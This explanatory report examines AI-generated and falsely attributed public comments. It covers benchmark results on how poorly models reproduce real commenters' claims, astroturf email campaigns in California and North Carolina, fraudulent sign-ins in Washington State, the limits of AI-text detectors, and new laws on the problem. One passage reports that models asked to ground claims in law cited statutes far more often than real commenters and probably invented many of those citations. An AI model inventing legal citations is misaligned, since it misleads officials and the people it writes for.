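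The models left out most of what every group said, and they missed unions' claims about as often as anyone else's. After the researchers adjusted for differences between dockets, each group's share of the claims that models reproduced was within about 4% of what chance would predict. The clearest losses were outright opposition, appeals to values and personal experience. Those losses would probably hurt individuals more than companies, because a company can pay someone to write the technical and legal arguments that models are more likely to reproduce.

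### Why personas did not solve the problem

A common way to make a model represent different groups is to tell it whom to speak for. Spangher and colleagues ran each model seven times per docket, once each as a company, a union, an advocacy group, an expert body, a government agency, a law firm and an individual, and pooled the answers.

Recall rose by 12 to 27 points, but four of the five models also wrote three to six times as many claims in total when they played these roles, and a longer list will match more real claims by chance. Precision rose by at most 2.2 points. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on representing diverse views, warns that a model can appear more pluralistic by generating more views, including some that nobody holds. Evaluators therefore need to check precision as well as recall.

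The personas affected which side a model took. GPT-5 agreed with union claims 76% of the time when it wrote as a government agency and 51% of the time when it wrote as an individual. But a model writing as a member of a group was barely more likely to reproduce that group's claims than those of other groups. A model told to write as a union had no information about what had gone wrong at a particular workplace.

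Giving the model facts worked somewhat better. When GPT-5 received evidence from real comments on other proposals, its precision rose from 18.1% to 24.7%, but its recall fell from 37.8% to 28.6%. Instructions about style could be misleading. In a side experiment, a model told to ground its claims in law cited a statute in 85.8% of them, compared with 15.9% of real claims. The researchers think many of those citations were probably invented.

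They also suspect that the formal language of a proposed rule makes models write more like lawyers and officials, but they did not test this. They tried only one short prompt for each persona, so a more elaborate approach might do better.

### A model is not a citizen

DOCKETBench had models predict the comments of an entire public. A person who asks an assistant for a comment usually has a view already, and an assistant told to oppose a rule will normally do so, so the 5.1% figure doesn't predict what share of AI-assisted comments would oppose a rule. The prompt's request for specific claims about individual provisions may also have lowered the figure, because it left little room for someone who wanted the whole rule withdrawn.

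The loss of personal experience is more likely to carry over to real comments. An assistant cannot know that a nurse was alone with thirty patients last Tuesday night unless she mentions it. If she types only "write a comment supporting the staffing rule", the assistant can only use general arguments or make something up.

Public comments were often uniform before AI, too. Spangher and colleagues studied 10.8 million comments from Regulations.gov, the US government's main site for public comments, and found 424 groups of at least 1,000 near-identical texts. Together, these groups made up about a fifth of the total. The largest contained 98,422 copies of one letter about national monuments. DOCKETBench counts each group once, so its human comments look more varied than the comments an agency receives.

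An assistant could therefore add or remove variety. Someone who would have sent a form letter might produce a slightly more individual comment with AI, while someone who would have written their own might produce a more generic one. The overall effect depends on which of these people use assistants, and DOCKETBench cannot measure that. Officials can easily see that identical form letters belong to one campaign, but if an assistant gives thousands of people the same argument in different words, officials may mistake it for independent agreement.

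### Restoring variety

The easiest remedy is to ask the model for more varied answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably raised the measured diversity of responses, and they argue that developers need not retrain models to achieve this. However, *Argument Collapse* found that even with prompts designed to increase diversity, a typical model recovered only 50% to 55% of the distinct main arguments that people had made, and often missed the narrower ones tied to a particular situation. The two findings are compatible, because a model can vary its answers without producing the reasons people have. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) also cites research in which collections of AI texts added new content more slowly than human ones, even after researchers changed the prompts or settings to encourage variety.

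Someone writing a single comment also has little reason to prompt for variety, because they want one good draft and cannot see that thousands of other people are receiving a similar one. The company running the assistant would have to introduce the variation itself, and it should not do so by giving people arguments they don't believe.

Another idea is to offer writers more than one assistant. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) sets up an experiment comparing people who write alone, with one general assistant, or with two that have different roles. The reasoning is that a single assistant may pull many writers towards the same ideas, but a second could distract them. Two assistants would help less if both ran on models that tend to produce the same arguments.

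Developers can also train models to include a wider range of views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one method, named after the range of opinions that a society considers acceptable. Its evaluation covers 60 questions and gives an answer credit for including a person's viewpoint among several others. Such answers suit a voter who wants to understand a debate, but a comment that surveys every side would not tell an agency what its sender thinks.

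The results from DOCKETBench suggest that the missing material has to come from the writer. Corpus and colleagues propose that a petition tool could require a longer description of the cause or ask people to edit the draft. Their main aim is to make petitioners feel the text is their own, but these steps could also add names, places and incidents that a model cannot supply. Röttger and colleagues measured less distortion when the writer provided a full draft, though they did not test whether this keeps different people's texts distinct. Providing more text would be hardest for people who turned to an assistant because they find writing hard. A tool could instead ask them a few short questions, such as what happened, where, and what they would change.

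## What has happened when AI-generated comments arrived in bulk?

News reports often describe a sudden flood of comments as "fake" or "AI-generated" without distinguishing the two. A large number of comments may only mean that a proposal affects many people. Similar comments may belong to a mass comment campaign, or people may have asked an AI to write for them. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* mentions a British service that lets residents register an objection to housing projects and automatically sends it to every project under review.

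None of this deceives officials about who is commenting, although the comments may contain less information than officials would expect from their number. A comment does deceive them when it carries the name of someone who did not write or approve it, even if it is the only such comment and a person wrote all of it.

### Why duplicate detection stops working

Officials can recognise a traditional letter-writing campaign because the copies share long runs of words. One common method splits each comment into overlapping sequences of three words, then divides the number of sequences that two comments share by the number of distinct sequences across both.

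"This rule will raise costs for families" contains five three-word sequences. If someone changes "families" to "renters", the two versions share four of six different sequences and score 0.67, which is high enough to suggest a common template. "Families will pay more if this rule passes" makes much the same point but shares no sequences with the original, so the pair scores 0.

A language model can easily write thousands of versions as different as that last one. An agency could instead use embeddings to look for comments with similar meanings, but this would not distinguish a campaign from people who independently dislike a rule for the same reason, because both would get high similarity scores.

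### Two cases from before ChatGPT

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission proposed repealing its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. The New York Attorney General's report *Fake Comments* (2021) found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. Broadband companies funded a $4.2 million campaign for repeal that produced about 8.5 million of the fake comments. The campaign's contractors were supposed to recruit real supporters with offers such as gift cards, but most fabricated people's consent. A 19-year-old college student submitted another 7.7 million comments, supporting net neutrality, under invented names.

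Some of the campaigners had already tried to disguise their copies. The data scientist Jeff Kao found about 1.3 million comments supporting repeal that came from one template with interchangeable phrases. He could still detect them because every version followed the same sentence structure.

Two years later Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, removed that weakness in a test described in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019). Idaho had asked the federal government for permission to add a work requirement to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Weiss trained GPT-2, an early language model, on comments about similar proposals and submitted 1,001 machine-written comments through the official website, 55% of the 1,810 received. He then told the agency what he had done and withdrew the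 comments. When he asked people to tell machine-written comments from human ones, they were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

The 2017 campaigns misused people's names without AI, and Weiss generated convincing comments with only a weak model. Anyone can now do both at once, though some suspicious campaigns since then may not have done so.

### Twenty thousand emails in Southern California

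The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted on two rules that would have encouraged a shift from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. The rules would have set manufacturers sales targets for electric heat pumps, rising to 90% of heater sales by 2036, and charged them a fee on each gas appliance. The agency estimated they would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths.

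Most items before the board attract fewer than ten comments. The board received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules, and it rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5. The Los Angeles Times later used public records to trace the emails to CiviClick, which markets itself as an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy. The investigation also appears in Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick for the campaign. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid.

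CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told a trade magazine that the campaign had approached more than half a million people from the company's database of advocates. That is about one email for every 25 people approached, so the number of emails alone is not strong evidence that they were faked.

Other details made the agency suspicious. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that several messages came from the same CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. One email thanked the agency's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own staff had drafted. Both details could have innocent explanations. A platform might send all its users' messages from one address, and whoever wrote the thank-you note might have been careless.

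Agency staff then asked 172 of the people named on the emails whether they knew about the messages. Only five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about it.

If those three people remembered correctly, at least three of the emails were falsely attributed. The check provides very little evidence about the other 20,000. The five were not a random sample. People angry to find a letter in their name may be especially likely to reply, and invented people cannot reply. Even in a random sample of five, three denials would be compatible with a true share of falsely attributed emails anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The agency told Takemura that it could not draw a definitive conclusion about the whole batch.

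With about 100 replies, the margin of error would shrink to roughly 10 percentage points either way. At the same response rate, the agency would have to contact about 3,400 people to get that many, and those who replied might still differ from those who did not. The agency would probably get a better estimate by persistently phoning a small random sample.

The evidence that AI wrote the emails is even weaker. The agency found their language patterns and metadata suspect but did not conclude that AI had written them, according to Planning Magazine. The original investigation could not establish how the campaign had used AI, despite the words "AI-Generated Comments" in Government Technology's headline. Clevinger has since denied that CiviClick used AI tools in this campaign, but confirmed that the company offers clients AI to personalise messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental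 group that supported the rules, told Takemura that he was "highly skeptical" of the denial. Clevinger has an interest in denying it, but the main public evidence against him is his company's own advertising. Even if he is right, his denial does not explain why three people knew nothing about emails sent in their names.

It is also unclear whether the emails changed the outcome. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision. In a sponsored article, Klink said CiviClick had "made the ultimate difference", but he later described the emails as one part of a larger effort in which almost 40 local governments opposed the rules. The local US attorney had also warned the board that he would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. Two changed votes would have reversed the result, so the emails or any of these other pressures may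 have been decisive.

### Disputed consent in the Bay Area and North Carolina

In late 2025, a smaller email campaign reached the board of the Bay Area Air District, which covers the region around San Francisco. The emails asked the district to study economic effects more thoroughly before adopting new rules. The Bay Area Council, a business group, had hired the company Speak4 to build a platform for local voters to email the board. The Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026) reports that a watchdog group obtained 85 of the emails through a public records request.

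Ten people whose names were on the emails told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had not sent them or agreed to the use of their names. One of the ten, Anthony Clewis of San Pablo, said his letter was "forged". Caltrain's *Correspondence as of March 13, 2026* (2026), a collection of letters to the local railway's board, includes the Chronicle article. According to the passenger who forwarded it to Caltrain, the council maintained that the ten people were mistaken.

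Ten denials among 85 emails are much stronger evidence than three among 20,000, but they do not establish that the other 75 were unauthorised. Green (2026) writes in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that concerned locals did not write or send dozens of the letters, which is more than the interviews support. Green also found that Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. Clewis's email is dated November 2025, so the payment came months after at least part of the campaign. The council did not answer questions about what the money was for. Speak4 advertises AI, but that does not show that AI wrote these emails.

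In July 2025, commissioners in Forsyth County, North Carolina, began receiving emails supporting a gas pipeline expansion by the company Williams. One commissioner, Dan Besse, estimated that there were 1,000 to 1,500. When Besse and the board's chair, Don Martin, replied to some of the senders, they heard back from constituents who knew nothing about the messages. Martin told a Williams employee at a public meeting that some of them did not know what the pipeline was.

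CiviClick had delivered these emails too. Carolina Political Review's *A Fossil Fuel Company Attempted to Fake a Grassroots Movement* (2025) links the campaign to AI by noting that CiviClick markets an AI message generator. But an ordinary template is the more likely explanation, because the emails were nearly identical and a campaign using AI to disguise its copies would presumably have varied them more.

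Williams and its employee Mike Atchie gave different accounts of how the senders had consented. *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline* (Soraghan, 2025) quotes the company as saying that residents had completed the steps on a web page and sent the emails themselves, and that some might have forgotten doing so. Atchie told the commissioners that Williams had asked outside groups to contact them. He said the senders had opted in "on a holistic basis" to support energy infrastructure, but he did not confirm that they had all agreed to the specific message about the pipeline.

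If Atchie's description is accurate, some people may have given general permission without seeing the email. That permission is enough to list someone as a supporter of gas, but not to send an official a first-person letter in their name that they have never read. Such a letter is falsely attributed even if the company can show that the person once ticked a form.

The campaign also failed: the commissioners unanimously passed a resolution asking federal officials to deny the pipeline a permit unless they resolved the county's safety and environmental concerns. Besse said the emails did not cause that outcome but did not help, because they made him wonder whether the company was equally careless about maintenance.

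If CiviClick and Speak4 kept logs of who completed each form and when, investigators could settle many of these disputes by comparing the logs with what the named people remember. Williams suggested that CiviClick could provide contact details for each sender, but Clevinger did not respond when Soraghan asked him about it. In March 2026, a group of California officials asked the state's attorney general and several district attorneys to investigate the campaigns there (Sierra Club, *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*, 2026).

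### Washington State's sign-ins

The Washington State Legislature lets people register as "pro" or "con" on a bill without writing anything. Before a House hearing in February 2026 on an income tax for millionaires, over 100,000 names appeared as "con" and fewer than 10,000 as "pro" or "other", according to KUOW's *Supporters claim fraudulent sign-ins made Washington's proposed millionaire's tax look unpopular*. The "con" names included Victoria Hunt, a state senator co-sponsoring the bill, who said someone had signed her in without permission.

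According to the Everett Post, the committee's chair, April Berg, said an initial review had found over 19,000 duplicate records and over 200 people who had been signed in without their knowledge. Invest in Washington Now, a campaign group that supports the tax, listed more than 100 sign-ins that it called confirmed frauds. Organisers counted 37,824 extra opposition sign-ins under repeated names across the House and Senate hearings.

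A duplicate name does not necessarily mean false attribution. One person may have signed in repeatedly under their own name, and different people can share a name, but neither is likely to explain names that appeared 50 to 100 times. Unmitigated Risk's *The Data Doesn’t Support the Narrative* (2026) objects that the campaign group examined only the "con" side. The group's count therefore cannot show whether opponents of the tax cheated more than supporters did.

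Even if all of Berg's 19,000 duplicates were on the "con" side, removing them would leave over 80,000 names, more than eight times as many as on the other side. The duplicates alone therefore do not account for the gap, though the remaining names were not necessarily genuine.

The headline of Techdirt's *37,000 Fake AI Comments Mysteriously Oppose Washington State’s Effort* (2026) calls these duplicates AI comments, although they contained no comments. *Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments* (Wilson, 2026) describes the campaign as apparently the first driven by an AI-backed system. The repeated names are evidence of automation at most, because either an AI agent or a simple script could have entered the same names thousands of times.

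| Campaign | Size | Evidence that AI wrote the text | Evidence of false attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern California, 2025 | More than 20,000 emails | CiviClick sells AI tools but denies using them here | Three of the five people who replied to the agency knew nothing about their emails |
| Bay Area, 2025 | 85 emails obtained | Speak4 advertises AI | Ten people deny sending or approving theirs |
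| North Carolina, 2025 | 1,000 to 1,500 emails | CiviClick sells AI tools, but the emails were nearly identical | Two commissioners report denials from constituents |
| Washington State, 2026 | More than 100,000 "con" sign-ins | None, since sign-ins contain no text | The committee chair reported over 200 people signed in without their knowledge |

### How common are AI-written comments?

Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that campaigns on energy projects and environmental rules often used "automation tools and artificial intelligence" to produce comments, according to Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). That phrase covers everything from a mail-merge program to a language model, so it gives little idea of how much of the text AI wrote.

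The Technology Policy Institute, a US think tank, ran every comment from two recent Federal Communications Commission proceedings through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. The institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* reports that Pangram classified 131 of the 144 comments, or 91%, as fully human-written and two as fully AI-generated. It found smaller amounts of apparently AI-written text in the other 11.

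Neither proceeding was a likely target for a mass campaign. One concerned the move from traditional telephone networks to internet-based ones, and the other satellite licensing. Most of the comments came from companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations, which try to influence such decisions with detailed legal and technical arguments. A thousand emails from residents about satellite spacing would look odd and probably achieve little. A campaign that depends on apparent public anger is much better suited to a rule that might raise the price of a water heater.

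People also use AI far more when a website offers it to them, as Corpus and colleagues found on Change.org. Petitions differ from agency comments, but this finding makes it unwise to conclude from two specialised proceedings that AI-written comments are rare everywhere.

### How detectors get it wrong

A typical AI detector learns which patterns are more common in human or machine writing, then uses them to score new texts. Its operator chooses the score above which a text counts as AI-written. Lowering that threshold catches more AI text but also produces more false positives, which are human texts flagged as AI-written. Short comments are especially difficult to classify because they contain few of these patterns, and a person's edits can make those harder to detect.

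A filing by the satellite company Embratel TVSAT shows how hard a score can be to interpret. Pangram divided the document into 17 overlapping passages. The first seven, which included the company's background and its views on foreign ownership, all scored 4% or less for AI. Many later passages scored above 50%, and a numbered list of proposals scored highest, at 79%. The institute thinks lawyers wrote the core of the filing and used AI for the more routine sections. That is plausible, but lawyers could also have written the routine sections themselves, since routine legal prose may resemble AI writing.

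False positives cause the most trouble when AI-written comments are rare. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 comments and uses a detector that catches 90% of AI-written text and wrongly flags 2% of human text. These rates are illustrative, not measurements of Pangram. If AI wrote 200 of the comments, or 2%, the detector catches 180 of them. It also flags 196 of the 9,800 comments that people wrote, so more than half of the flagged comments are human.

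In general, if *b* is the share of comments that AI wrote, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of human comments that it wrongly flags, then:

share of flagged comments that people wrote = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + sb]

The same detector does much better when AI-written comments are common:

| Comments that AI wrote | AI comments flagged | Human comments flagged | Share of flagged comments that people wrote |
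|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 180 | 196 | 52% |
| 10% | 900 | 180 | 17% |
| 30% | 2,700 | 140 | 5% |

A detector with a 2% false positive rate would flag about three of 144 human-written comments on average. Pangram classified two of the FCC comments as fully AI-generated. Both classifications could be mistakes if its false positive rate is that high, but they are probably correct if the rate is far lower.

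An agency that only wants to know how common AI writing is can correct for these errors, provided it knows the detector's error rates. In the first row of the table, the detector flags 376 of 10,000 comments, or 3.76%. Subtracting the false positive rate and dividing by the difference between the two rates recovers the true share:

b = (0.0376 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.02

The calculation cannot show which 196 people the detector wrongly flagged. An agency that threw out every flagged comment would throw out theirs too, along with comments from people who used an assistant because they find writing hard and who read and approved every word.

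Even a perfect AI-text detector would not identify falsely attributed comments, because it examines the text and not whether the named person agreed to send it. If the FCC had run one on the 2017 net neutrality comments, the detector would have correctly classified the millions of fake ones as human-written.

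## How do public bodies read comments, and what weight do numbers carry?

If a federal agency and a city council received the same 20,000 emails, the agency would have to deal with the points raised in them, while the council might be more interested in how many voters seem to be angry.

### What the law asks of an agency

The Administrative Procedure Act requires a US agency to consider comments, answer the significant ones and give reasons for its rule. A comment is significant, roughly, if it raises a point that, if correct, could change the decision.

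None of this involves counting comments, so an agency can adopt a rule that 90% of commenters oppose, as long as it has the legal authority and answers their objections. But a court can put a rule on hold because the agency failed to answer a single point. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court did this to a federal air pollution plan because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had probably not given a reasoned answer to commenters who asked whether the plan would still make sense if some states dropped out of it. The decision did not depend on how many commenters had asked.

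Regulators also seem to prefer substantive comments. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. The number of comments may still have some influence. The same review cites research finding that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, but it also cites other work finding that mass comment campaigns had little measurable effect.

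### Why boards and legislators count

Elected officials usually have no duty to answer each argument in writing, and they have good reason to count letters, because each may come from a voter. Appointed boards, such as the Southern California air district's, often include local politicians, who may think the same way.

Legislators' offices were poor at recognising AI-written emails even when the models were weak. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 30,000 emails about policy issues, some written by GPT-3 and the rest by people, to about 7,000 US state legislators. The response rate was less than two percentage points lower for the AI-written emails. The experiment measured replies, not votes, so it cannot show whether the emails changed anyone's position.

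Bulk AI comments can therefore mislead a board about how much support a proposal has. For an agency, the main problem is finding the few comments that matter. It can answer 50,000 identical letters with one response, but if an AI has worded each letter differently, staff or software must check them all for new points, and missing one could lead a court to overturn the rule. Invented studies and statutes would add to the work because staff would have to look them up.

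Small local governments face both problems. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator, told a legislative committee about a city of under 10,000 people receiving as many as 50,000 comments two days before a meeting, according to a CalMatters transcript. One person reading a comment a minute would need 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks, to read them all.

### How often agencies respond

DOCKET provides the best evidence on what comments achieve at federal agencies, but its results cover far fewer than its 42.3 million comments. Almost three-quarters of the comments went to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and Spangher and colleagues have not yet matched these with agency responses or rules. Of the 11.7 million comments sent to agencies that use Regulations.gov, about 8.3 million had text that the software could analyse.

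The researchers linked about 18% of comments to an agency response. When they counted each group of near-identical comments once, the share ranged from 27% to 87% across agencies. That estimate comes from a sample of likely matches, so it may be too high.

Specific comments seem more likely to get a response. DOCKETBench found responses to 6.5% of all comments in its 558 dockets, and to 17% of medium and long comments that were not form letters. Among groups of comments that software had matched to a particular provision, the figure was 54%. Part of this difference may arise because software can more easily find the answer to a specific point than to a general complaint.

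Agencies often reject the comments they respond to. The table shows how they reacted to those comments and how often the comments' wording then appeared in the final rule.

| Agency's response | Share of answered comments | Share with wording taken up |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 25% | 74% |
| Partly agrees | 11% | 53.1% |
| Disagrees | 35% | 2.6% |

In another study, which Tran and colleagues summarise, Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. About two-thirds of the time when agencies cited a comment, they made no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record they can defend in court while keeping control of the policy. This would explain why they often cite comments from well-resourced groups and then reject them, since those groups can presumably afford to sue.

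### How the researchers matched comments to rules

Spangher and colleagues needed to connect millions of comments with particular sentences in rules, so they used a series of models:

1. Language models split rules into single provisions, comments into single claims, and each agency's discussion of the comments into separate responses.
2. Software converted these pieces of text into embeddings and searched for those with similar meanings. For each agency response, it retrieved the 500 closest claims.
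3. A smaller model, trained on about 48,000 pairs that GPT-5-mini had labelled, removed the least likely matches.
4. GPT-5-mini judged the remaining pairs.

To measure how often agencies used commenters' wording, the researchers then took 1,000 matched pairs in which the agency had changed or added a provision. GPT-5-mini compared each comment with the final rule and, for changed provisions, with the proposal as well. The agency had borrowed directly from the comment in 10.8% of the 800 pairs with changed provisions and 26% of the 200 with added ones. In another 11.8% and 32%, respectively, it had addressed the comment's concern in its own words.

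These percentages cover only comments already matched to a provision that changed or was new, so they don't measure the share of all comments that succeed. The sample is also fairly small. With sampling error alone, the true figure for added provisions could be anywhere from about 20% to 32%.

The researchers checked the matching against the FCC's 2017 net neutrality decision, which, unusually, cited individual comments by number. Cassandra Handan-Nader had earlier recovered about 1,200 links between comments and responses from that decision, and the new system found 88% of them. Accuracy varied between agencies. The smaller model in step 3 did well on comments to the Federal Aviation Administration and three other agencies, but very badly at six agencies for which the researchers had at most 25 true matches to test it on.

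A human reviewer checked the model's wording labels on 70 pairs and agreed with 80% of the 51 that the model had classified as direct borrowing. That rate is hard to interpret because the reviewer, who could not see the model's answers, also found borrowed language in most of the other 19. The model may have missed real borrowing, or the reviewer may have been too ready to see it because the researchers had highlighted the shared words.

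### Why shared wording does not prove influence

Even when a final rule matches a comment perfectly, the comment may not be the reason. In one of the researchers' strongest examples, the Federal Aviation Administration proposed a restricted area of airspace. A commenter argued for a temporary flight restriction instead, noting that the area would be active on fewer than 36 days a year. The final rule kept the restricted area but capped its use at 36 days. The commenter presumably got the figure from the existing plans for the airspace, and the agency could have done the same.

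A case about air travel is more convincing. The Department of Transportation proposed that airlines tell passengers when their wheelchairs had been loaded and unloaded. A commenter suggested also telling them when a wheelchair had not been loaded. The final rule requires airlines to tell passengers, before the cabin door closes, whether their wheelchair is on board and whether it was too large to fit. The commenter's idea was missing from the proposal and appeared in the final rule, but other commenters or the department's staff could also have suggested it.

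An agency's stated agreement with a comment is strongly linked to its use of the comment's wording. This is further evidence that comments matter, but it is not conclusive, because an agency may agree with a comment that recommends what it already planned to do.

The method can also miss influence. If a comment persuaded an agency to delete a provision, or to keep one that others had attacked, the final rule contains no new wording to match. Agencies dropped about 43% of the proposed provisions in the dockets where the researchers could compare the proposed and final rules. So the 11% to 26% range could overstate or understate how often comments make a difference.

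### Software that reads for officials

Offices that receive many comments usually begin by grouping near-duplicates, so staff can read one copy of each form letter. Spangher and colleagues reduced 10.8 million comments to 7.9 million groups this way, though the method can fail on AI-written variations.

Staff or software then sort the comments by theme and summarise them. The researchers report, for example, that the Department of Health and Human Services used AI to analyse comments on a 2024 proposal for Head Start, the federal preschool programme. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has tested AI tools on comments about environmental reviews, and the contractor ICF sells comment-analysis software called CommentWorks.

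The British government has built its own tool, Consult, which in 2025 sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish Government consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Officials checked the themes Consult had identified, and the British government described the tool's results as nearly identical to the officials' own.

Such tools are attractive because they are cheap. Spangher and colleagues spent $67.60 extracting 676,000 provisions from nearly 40,000 proposed and final rules. But a small mistake in the instructions can distort the results. In their first test, GPT-5-mini identified only 67% of 274 known links from the net neutrality decision. It had treated comments the agency rejected as unaddressed. After the researchers explained that a response can address both supporters and opponents, agreement rose to 96%. They discovered the problem only because they had a set of correct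 answers. An agency that trusted its software without such a test might overlook many of the objections it had to answer.

Sorting also loses information if each comment gets only one label. A nurse's comment on a staffing rule might be about safety, cost and fairness at once. Summaries could narrow the record further. Models overused procedural arguments in DOCKETBench, so the researchers worry that an AI summary would tell an agency "what the median lawyer would have said". But they tested models on writing comments, not on summarising them.

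Simpler shortcuts, such as skipping short comments, also have drawbacks. In their study of the evidence in comments on AI policy, Tran and colleagues excluded 10,452 of 13,698 comments because they were under two pages long. About 80% of the excluded comments came from individuals. Excluding them was reasonable for research on citations, but an agency that did the same would mostly be skipping members of the public. Some of them have expertise to offer. Spangher and colleagues classified nearly one in ten comments from individuals as technical.

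### Labels and checks for humans

In 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, encouraged agencies to use software to find duplicate comments and to consider posting one example of an identical comment instead of every copy. It also said that people should be able to ask agencies to remove or anonymize comments that carry their names but that they did not send. These fairly modest steps would place little burden on genuine participants. But people can complain about a false comment only if they discover it, and agencies are free to ignore the recommendations.

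The Comment Integrity and Management Act would turn some of this into law. The July 2026 text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026), would require agencies to check, "to the greatest extent possible", that a human submitted each electronic comment. Agencies would also have to label comments from mass campaigns.

A check on who submits a comment would stop a simple script, but it would not reveal who wrote the text or whether the named person agreed to it. A campaign worker could pass the check and still file a letter in a stranger's name. Depending on how agencies carried it out, the check could also make commenting harder for people with disabilities or little computer experience.

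The bill's treatment of AI-written text is more worrying for people who rely on an assistant. It defines a computer-generated comment as one whose substance comes primarily from software, and requires each agency to set a policy on posting and considering such comments. The bill has a clause stating that it does not affect how agencies consider mass comments, but no such clause for computer-generated ones. An agency might therefore give less weight to a comment that an AI wrote at someone's request, even if that person read and approved it. Agencies would presumably still have to answer significant points, including those written by AI.

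An earlier version passed the House without opposition in May 2024 (Government Executive, *House bill targets AI-generated comments in rulemaking*, 2024) but did not become law. A House committee approved the new version by 24 votes to 19 in July 2026, with only Republicans voting for it and only Democrats against, according to Legis1. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists no later action. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

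### California's new law

California has gone further with SB 1159, Cabaldon's bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which should take effect on 1 January 2027. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), changes seven state laws on public records, meetings, rulemaking and planning. It excludes AI systems from the terms "person" and "member of the public" where those laws give rights to either.

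The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) summarises the law as requiring that comments at local government meetings come from "real people, not AI bots". People may still use AI to take part themselves, including as an assistive technology for a disability, but their use must be "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation" in volume and frequency. Someone who asks Claude to write one letter should be within that limit, but a resident who uses AI to object to every housing project in the city might exceed it.

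The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis written before the final amendments, describes two groups' opposition to the bill. Oakland Privacy pointed out that people can comment at local meetings anonymously or under an alias, and feared that officials would have to invade their privacy to check whether they were human. The First Amendment Coalition worried that an agency could declare someone an AI and then ignore that person's comment or records request. The committee responded with amendments that protected people's own use of AI, but the law still sets no procedure for someone whom an official mistakes for a machine.

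The law also forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a government agency, although the section sets no penalty of its own. The ban applies only if the sender used AI. CiviClick denies using AI in the Southern California campaign. If that is true, the ban would not have covered those emails, even if all of them had been unauthorised.

Officials may use a "disclosure verification tool" to look for AI. The committee said in June that the state's AI transparency law requires companies to provide tools that detect AI-generated images, audio and video. These tools would help little with a written comment.

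### Identity, disclosure and random samples

Stricter identity checks would make false attribution harder, but they could silence a worker who wants to report a danger without their employer finding out, or an immigrant who is afraid to give the government an address. A council that wants to know what its residents think has a reason to ask where a commenter lives, while an agency can check a calculation or a legal argument without knowing who sent it. Identity matters more to the agency when a comment relies on personal experience.

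A cheaper option is to email each sender a link and ask them to confirm the message. People could still use an alias, and anyone whose email address a campaign had used without permission would find out before the vote. However, a campaign could still create thousands of email accounts.

Asking commenters to disclose their use of AI would mostly affect honest people. Officials might take those who admitted it less seriously, including people who use an assistant because of a disability, while anyone running a deceptive campaign could lie. If the question were yes-or-no, someone who had AI correct a comma would also give the same answer as someone who had it write the whole letter. It would make more sense to ask the organisers of mass campaigns to disclose who paid, how they used AI and what each person had agreed to. A company has more to lose from a false statement than an anonymous individual,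 and ordinary commenters would have nothing extra to fill in.

If a board wants to know how much support a proposal has, it could survey a random sample of residents instead of counting emails. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, and campaigns can't change the result by sending more letters. The sample would include people who never write to officials, provided they agree to answer. But a survey costs money, and respondents may know little about the proposal. A citizens' assembly addresses that lack of knowledge by giving a smaller random group time to hear evidence and discuss it, but it costs more per person.

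Random selection is much less suited to finding unexpected problems. The Southern California air district covers about 17 million people. If a rule created a serious difficulty for 17,000 of them, a random sample of 1,000 would include one of those people on average and might include none, so the people affected would still need a way to write in.

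## What should an assistant do when asked for a view, a vote or a draft?

Public bodies can deal with a comment only after someone sends it, but AI companies can act earlier because they decide how their assistants respond when a person asks what to think about a tax, whom to vote for or how to word a letter. Staying neutral, the obvious instruction, can mean several different things, and each has drawbacks.

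### Why complete neutrality is out of reach

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no assistant can be fully neutral, in the sense of favouring no political viewpoint over another. Neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which some people rank more highly than others do. Moderate views are not neutral either, because they are also a political position. Staying silent tends to help whichever side is already stronger.

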